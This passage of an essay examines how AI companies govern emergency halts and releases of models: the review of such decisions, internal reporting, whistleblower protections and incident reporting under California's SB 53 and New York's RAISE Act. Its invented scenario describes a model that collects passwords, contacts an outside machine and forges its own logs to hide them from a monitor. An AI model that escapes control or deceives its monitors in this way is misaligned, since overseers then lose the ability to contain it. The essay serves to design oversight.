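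Reports may be six months apart, but the wait can be longer because each report covers the situation on a date up to thirty days before publication. Suppose one report covers the situation on 1 January and appears on 31 January. If Anthropic starts using a new model internally on 2 January, the first report to cover it may not appear until the end of July, almost seven months after the decision, and the model stays in use in the meantime. The separate thirty-day analysis of an unusually risky internal model does not have to revisit the original decision.

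This process ends without a ratification vote. The chief executive and the RSO approve each report, so the two officers who probably made the decision also approve the account of whether it was reasonable. The LTBT's right to call for an outside review is the best chance of a fresh judgement, but the trustees would have to notice that something was wrong.

The promise also has a gap, which may be accidental, because it covers only models that Anthropic is still using on the report's coverage date. If the company deployed a model internally in February, had a bad scare and withdrew it in March, a report with a coverage date in April would not clearly have to review the decision, even though a company could learn most from that sort of decision. The promise also omits decisions to halt a model, so an RSO who stopped one for no good reason would not have to defend the halt under this clause.

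A written review still gives an officer a reason to decide carefully, because the officer knows that at least 200 colleagues will read an unredacted account of the decision. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. This check could reveal that a report had left out a required review, but it does not assess whether the decision was wise.

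### When the reviewer depends on the officer

All these reviews depend on the reviewers getting the facts. Suppose the chair writes in a memo to the committee on Sunday morning that "the logs clearly showed an escape", without mentioning that a forgotten test might explain them. Four members could discuss the memo for an hour and ratify the halt unanimously without having checked anything. The engineers should send the committee the raw logs at the same time as the chair sends the memo.

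Kolter has a right to attend the company's board meetings and to receive whatever its directors receive about safety. These rights don't keep him informed if the executives haven't told the board.

Employees can fill such gaps if they feel free to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the SSC and the SAG a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They warned that the dismissals, and the way the company had talked about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They give one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to fire them. But even if it did, employees who don't know what the three did wrong may decide it's safer not to contact the committee.

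Outside assessors are a possible alternative, because they could tell the SSC about a problem that the company's own managers had played down. OpenAI admitted Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026, and its protocols for them cover discussions with employees and the resolution of disputes. Their usefulness in an emergency would depend on whether they could reach the committee directly at the weekend.

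### Removing the officer

Removing the officer is the most drastic safeguard and in some ways the least precise. Whoever appoints the officer can usually start the process and sometimes finish it within a day. The officer's last order stands until a successor or the committee changes it, so a board that dismisses a chair for wrongly releasing a model still has to withdraw the model. NHS England's board also has the milder option of taking back any power it has delegated and leaving the person in post.

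At OpenAI, the chief executive appears to have the power to remove the SAG's chair, and is the wrong person to have it. Suppose a future rule let the chair halt a model on Saturday night against the chief executive's wishes. Without anyone breaking the rule, the chief executive could appoint a new chair on Sunday morning, and the new chair could lift the halt before the committee met. Anthropic may have a similar weakness. The RSO is a member of staff, presumably under the chief executive, and the policy doesn't protect the RSO from dismissal, so one of the two people who must agree may be able to fire the other.

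The SEC's duty officer is much better protected from dismissal than the SAG's chair. The duty officer is a commissioner, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, so the SEC's chair can't remove them. A company could copy some of this protection by requiring the SSC's consent before anyone dismisses the SAG's chair, and by keeping a halt in force until the committee votes, even if the SAG's chair is replaced before then.

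A board with the formal power to remove someone may be unable to make the removal last. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to dismiss Altman as chief executive, and did so in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. But nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*, the episode set off the effort to restructure the company.

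The directors had the legal right to make the decision, but it depended on other people's willingness to keep working, and the directors had neither prepared those people for it nor explained it well afterwards. A smaller step might have held. Few engineers would resign because a committee had asked for another two weeks of tests, and Kolter met no resistance when the SSC later made formal requests for delay. A board can use the power to halt one model for two weeks with little risk of resignations, but if it can only dismiss the chief executive, it may wait until the damage is done.

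## What must be reported, and to whom

A committee can ratify or reverse an emergency order only if it knows the order was given. In the invented case, the chair might take the model off forty servers at 11:20 p.m. and tell only the engineer who carries out the order. The other members could then first hear of it on Monday, from someone complaining about the lost work. A prompt written report prevents this and makes the power harder to abuse in other ways.

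If the deadline for review is counted from the chair's report, the chair can delay the review by reporting late. The deadline should be counted from the time of the order, as recorded in the server logs.

The report also records the chair's reasons before anyone knows how things turned out. By Sunday afternoon, the engineers may have traced the cause to Friday's forgotten test. Even an honest chair who writes an account then will probably remember having more doubts than he or she had. If the committee votes on whether the order was reasonable at the time, it needs the account written on Saturday night.

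Over a year or two, the reports show how often and how well the chair uses the power. Suppose the chair has ordered twenty halts and each time put the chance of a real threat at 20%. About four of the threats should have been real. If none were, either the estimates were too high or they were right and no threat was real by chance, which has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, if the alerts were unrelated. The log should include serious alerts the chair didn't act on, because otherwise a chair who ignored nearly all of them would seem to have an excellent record.

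### A record for the Saturday-night halt

An adequate record gives the time, the evidence, the alternatives, the people consulted and the expected end of the order. It should also name the power the chair is using. The dispute over the nuclear regulator's chairman lasted so long partly because he never said which power he was using. An example record for the hypothetical halt follows.

| Item | Entry |
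|---|---|
| Time | Alert at 11:00 p.m. on Saturday, San Francisco time. Order at 11:20. Record written at 11:45. |
| Order | Model off all forty internal servers. Engineers to disconnect the servers without wiping them. |
| Power used | Chair's power to order a provisional halt. Listed event: the model seems to have used a password nobody gave it. |
| Evidence seen | The monitor's alert and ten minutes with one server's logs, which show collected passwords and a connection to an outside machine. |
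| Not known | Whether an engineer set this up as a test. Whether the copies on the other thirty-nine servers did the same. |
| Estimate | About one chance in five of a real escape. |
| Alternatives | Isolating the one server: done at 11:05, but the other copies may have the same passwords. Cutting only the internet connection: would leave internal systems exposed. |
| Consulted | Engineer on call, who agreed. Committee member in San Francisco, no answer. Engineer who ran Friday's tests, no answer, message left. |
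| Likely cost | A night's work for the engineers. Monday's launch may slip. |
| Expected end | Urgent session at 1 a.m., or full committee at 8 a.m. The halt holds until the committee votes. |

The chair should give the order before writing this, which could take about ten minutes. The committee will probably find "Not known" and "Alternatives" the most useful entries, because a chair who had already settled on an answer would struggle most to fill them in honestly.

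The company should keep the record where neither the chair nor the model can change it, because a model that has collected passwords might be able to edit an ordinary shared document. If the chair learns more later, the chair should add the correction below the original entry. It would be even better if the software that shuts down the servers automatically notified all five committee members, so that the first notice didn't depend on the chair.

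### What staff can find out

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to document both the reports made to the SAG and the group's "decision and reasoning". Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, though the company can limit what it shares when information is highly sensitive.

This works well for a decision that goes through the SAG. But if the chief executive decides without the SAG, as the framework allows, there is no SAG decision to document and no recommendation to summarise. An employee who asked might get only the test results, and employees can't ask unless they know there is something to ask about.

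The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, fills part of this gap. Under it, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. The SAG's recommendations inform the justification "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI should write one even if the group never met. But the justification explains only why a model may go ahead, so a chair or chief executive who stopped a model would not have to write one.

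OpenAI's staff can raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework "or about its implementation". The second phrase would let an employee object if a chief executive regularly decided without the SAG, even though doing so would not violate the framework. OpenAI promises to track such reports and investigate them appropriately.

Anthropic has a separate policy for reports that it has violated its Responsible Scaling Policy. A new version, released internally in February 2026 and posted in March, added ways to report and let employees ask informally about a possible violation. According to AIWI, a group focused on AI whistleblowing, the earlier version explicitly did not cover all misconduct, and Anthropic said that other policies, not then public, covered the rest.

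That limit could matter after an emergency. The chief executive and the RSO decide together on plans for release, so an engineer who learned that one of them had approved a release alone would have a violation to report. But if one of them had stopped a model alone, the engineer might have no violation to report, because the policy has no rule on who may give such an order. The informal route seems well suited to that case, since the engineer may only want to know whether the order was allowed.

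### Reporting the officer who receives the reports

At Anthropic, the RSO receives and handles reports of noncompliance, and is also one of the people most likely to be reported. The main protection is that staff can choose who receives their report. The policy requires Anthropic to accept anonymous reports and to offer staff at least one recipient who is an executive and does not report to the RSO. A complaint about the RSO must also go to a Board member.

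The Board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company found to be unsubstantiated, so an RSO can't hide a complaint from the Board just by finding no merit in it. But the policy doesn't bar the RSO from also receiving reports about their own conduct, and it doesn't specify who investigates or who writes the updates. A company could close these gaps by adding one sentence that excludes the accused officer from the whole process.

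Anonymity protects people less than usual in an emergency. Perhaps four people knew about the chair's order on Saturday night, and a complaint that mentions the ten minutes spent on the logs could only have come from one or two of them.

California law offers stronger protection. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, added rules on whistleblowers at companies that train the largest models. According to FindLaw's copy of the labour code, a large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. It must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses. The exception doesn't forbid anyone to inform the accused person.

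Suppose an engineer reports the chair and is dismissed three days later. In court, she would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. She could also ask for a temporary order while the case continued, and the judge would have to consider whether her dismissal might deter colleagues from speaking up.

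Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer on call very likely qualifies, but a salesperson who overheard the chair on the phone probably doesn't and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The report must also reveal either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's safety rules. A report that the chair didn't ask the committee does not, on its face, meet either condition.

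New York's AI safety law gives less help. Legislators dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### What companies must tell the authorities

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, defines four kinds:

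- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm (the law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in property damage, from one incident)
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

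The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that there was an incident, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
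| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, if the office agrees to the schedule |
| Public summary of incidents | Yearly from 1 January 2027, anonymised and aggregated | Yearly from 1 January 2028, anonymised and aggregated |

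When a reporting deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. If the July break-in at Hugging Face had counted as a critical safety incident, and OpenAI was considered to have discovered it only on 20 July, when it linked the break-in to its own models, the deadline would have been 4 August in California and, had New York's law been in force, 23 July there. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either date. It isn't clear that the break-in would have counted, though. The published accounts mention no injuries, so it would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had only done things it failed to notice.

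Companies first make that judgment themselves. Under OpenAI's response plan, staff assess how severe an incident is, investigate it and then analyse whether any law requires a report. New York's wording leaves less room for delay, because a company can't postpone the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it updates its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. This could happen after a serious incident or after further training that makes the model more capable. Every six months, the company also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. If OpenAI finds that it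 has not adhered to the Code, it commits to drafting and carrying out a plan to correct this.

This approach is closer to a report on a decision because it starts from the company's reasons for going ahead. A chair who approved a model at midnight on almost no evidence would have little or no justification to show, and a regulator who asked for it might notice. But OpenAI does not describe any duty to record who approved the model or whether a committee voted.

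### An emergency stop and a quiet approval

Two invented decisions show how much could go unreported under these laws. In the first, the chair halts the model at 11:20 p.m. on Saturday. At 10 a.m. on Sunday, the committee establishes that the model had forged entries in its own logs to hide the passwords from the monitor, and judges that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The company must now report it within 15 days under California's law. Under New York's law, it would have until Wednesday morning, or until late Tuesday night if the chair already knew enough when giving the order.

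Both states' reporting forms must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The regulator would learn what the model had done, but not whether the chair had acted alone or all five members had voted, unless the company chose to mention it.

If the model had collected the passwords without deceiving anyone, and had been halted before it hurt anybody, the company would probably have nothing to report, so the authorities are less likely to hear about halts that prevent harm.

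In the second case, a hospital group under attack asks the company on a Thursday evening for a new model that could help find the flaw the attackers are using. The committee has not reviewed the model, but the chair alone approves its release within the hour and does not tell the other members. The model works, the hospitals recover and no one is hurt. Because no critical safety incident has occurred, neither state's reporting deadline starts, even though a release by one person is the more dangerous use of the power.

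The company would have to publish a transparency report no later than the release, because the model is new and goes to an outside customer. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework, but need not include who approved the release. If the chair had given the model only to the company's own engineers, this would not be deployment under the law, and no transparency report would be due. The quarterly summary for the authorities covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so if the chair skipped the assessment, the company might have nothing to summarise.

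A company can close much of this gap by writing its emergency rule into the safety framework that both states require it to publish. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks. If the framework required the committee to approve every release and the chair to tell it of every halt, the chair's secret approval of a release would break the law as well as the company's rules. In California, the whistleblower rules would then protect an employee who reported the approval, because it would violate SB 53. In New York, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A public claim that the committee had reviewed the model might also violate the ban on materially misleading statements.

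The drawback is that companies might respond by keeping their rules vague. OpenAI's governance framework refers readers to Appendix B for who decides, and Appendix B lets the chief executive act without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so approval by the chief executive alone would comply. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically a breach of state law. A company can also wait up to 30 days to publish a change to its framework.

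### What disclosure costs

An emergency report often describes a weakness the company hasn't yet fixed. If the chair's record of Saturday night appeared online on Sunday, attackers would learn that the model could collect passwords from internal servers, and perhaps how. Limiting who can read the report reduces this risk. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page that links to the state's reporting portal, says developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially, and SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

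Companies also share some information only with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but notes that details of how they use it are unclear. Such an exchange could warn a competitor within hours about a flaw in shared software, but it would do little to restrain a chair, because competitors have no authority over one another's committees.

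Publicity may also discourage cautious halts. In the earlier example, the threshold for a provisional halt was a risk of 2/25, or 8%. Suppose the chair expects embarrassing headlines after a false alarm and privately counts a needless halt as 5 units worse. The chair's own threshold rises to 7/30, or 23%, so a chair who put the risk at 20% on Saturday night would leave the model running.

The same effect is useful for releases. A chair who expects to defend a solo approval in public will probably hesitate before giving one, and in most cases should. A company could therefore keep the details of a halt confidential for longer than those of a release. In either case, the committee would still need the full record immediately, and the board would need it within a day or so. When a release fixes a security flaw, the company could wait to publish the technical details until customers have installed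 the fix.

Confidentiality is also risky, because a delay meant to last until a flaw is repaired can easily become permanent. The company should set a publication date when it files the record, and someone other than the chair should decide on any extension. Under SB 53, a developer that removes sensitive passages from the documents it must publish has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A company could treat its emergency records the same way.

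The state's yearly summaries are a poor substitute for a company's own count of its emergency decisions. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The figures will be anonymised and combined, so ten incidents at one company could look the same as one incident at each of ten companies. Emergency decisions that involved no incident won't appear. A company could publish its own count every quarter. It might report, for example, that the chair ordered four provisional halts and no releases, and that the committee ratified three of the halts and lifted one. Those numbers would be of almost no use to an attacker, but a sudden rise in them would give the board and the public a reason to ask questions.
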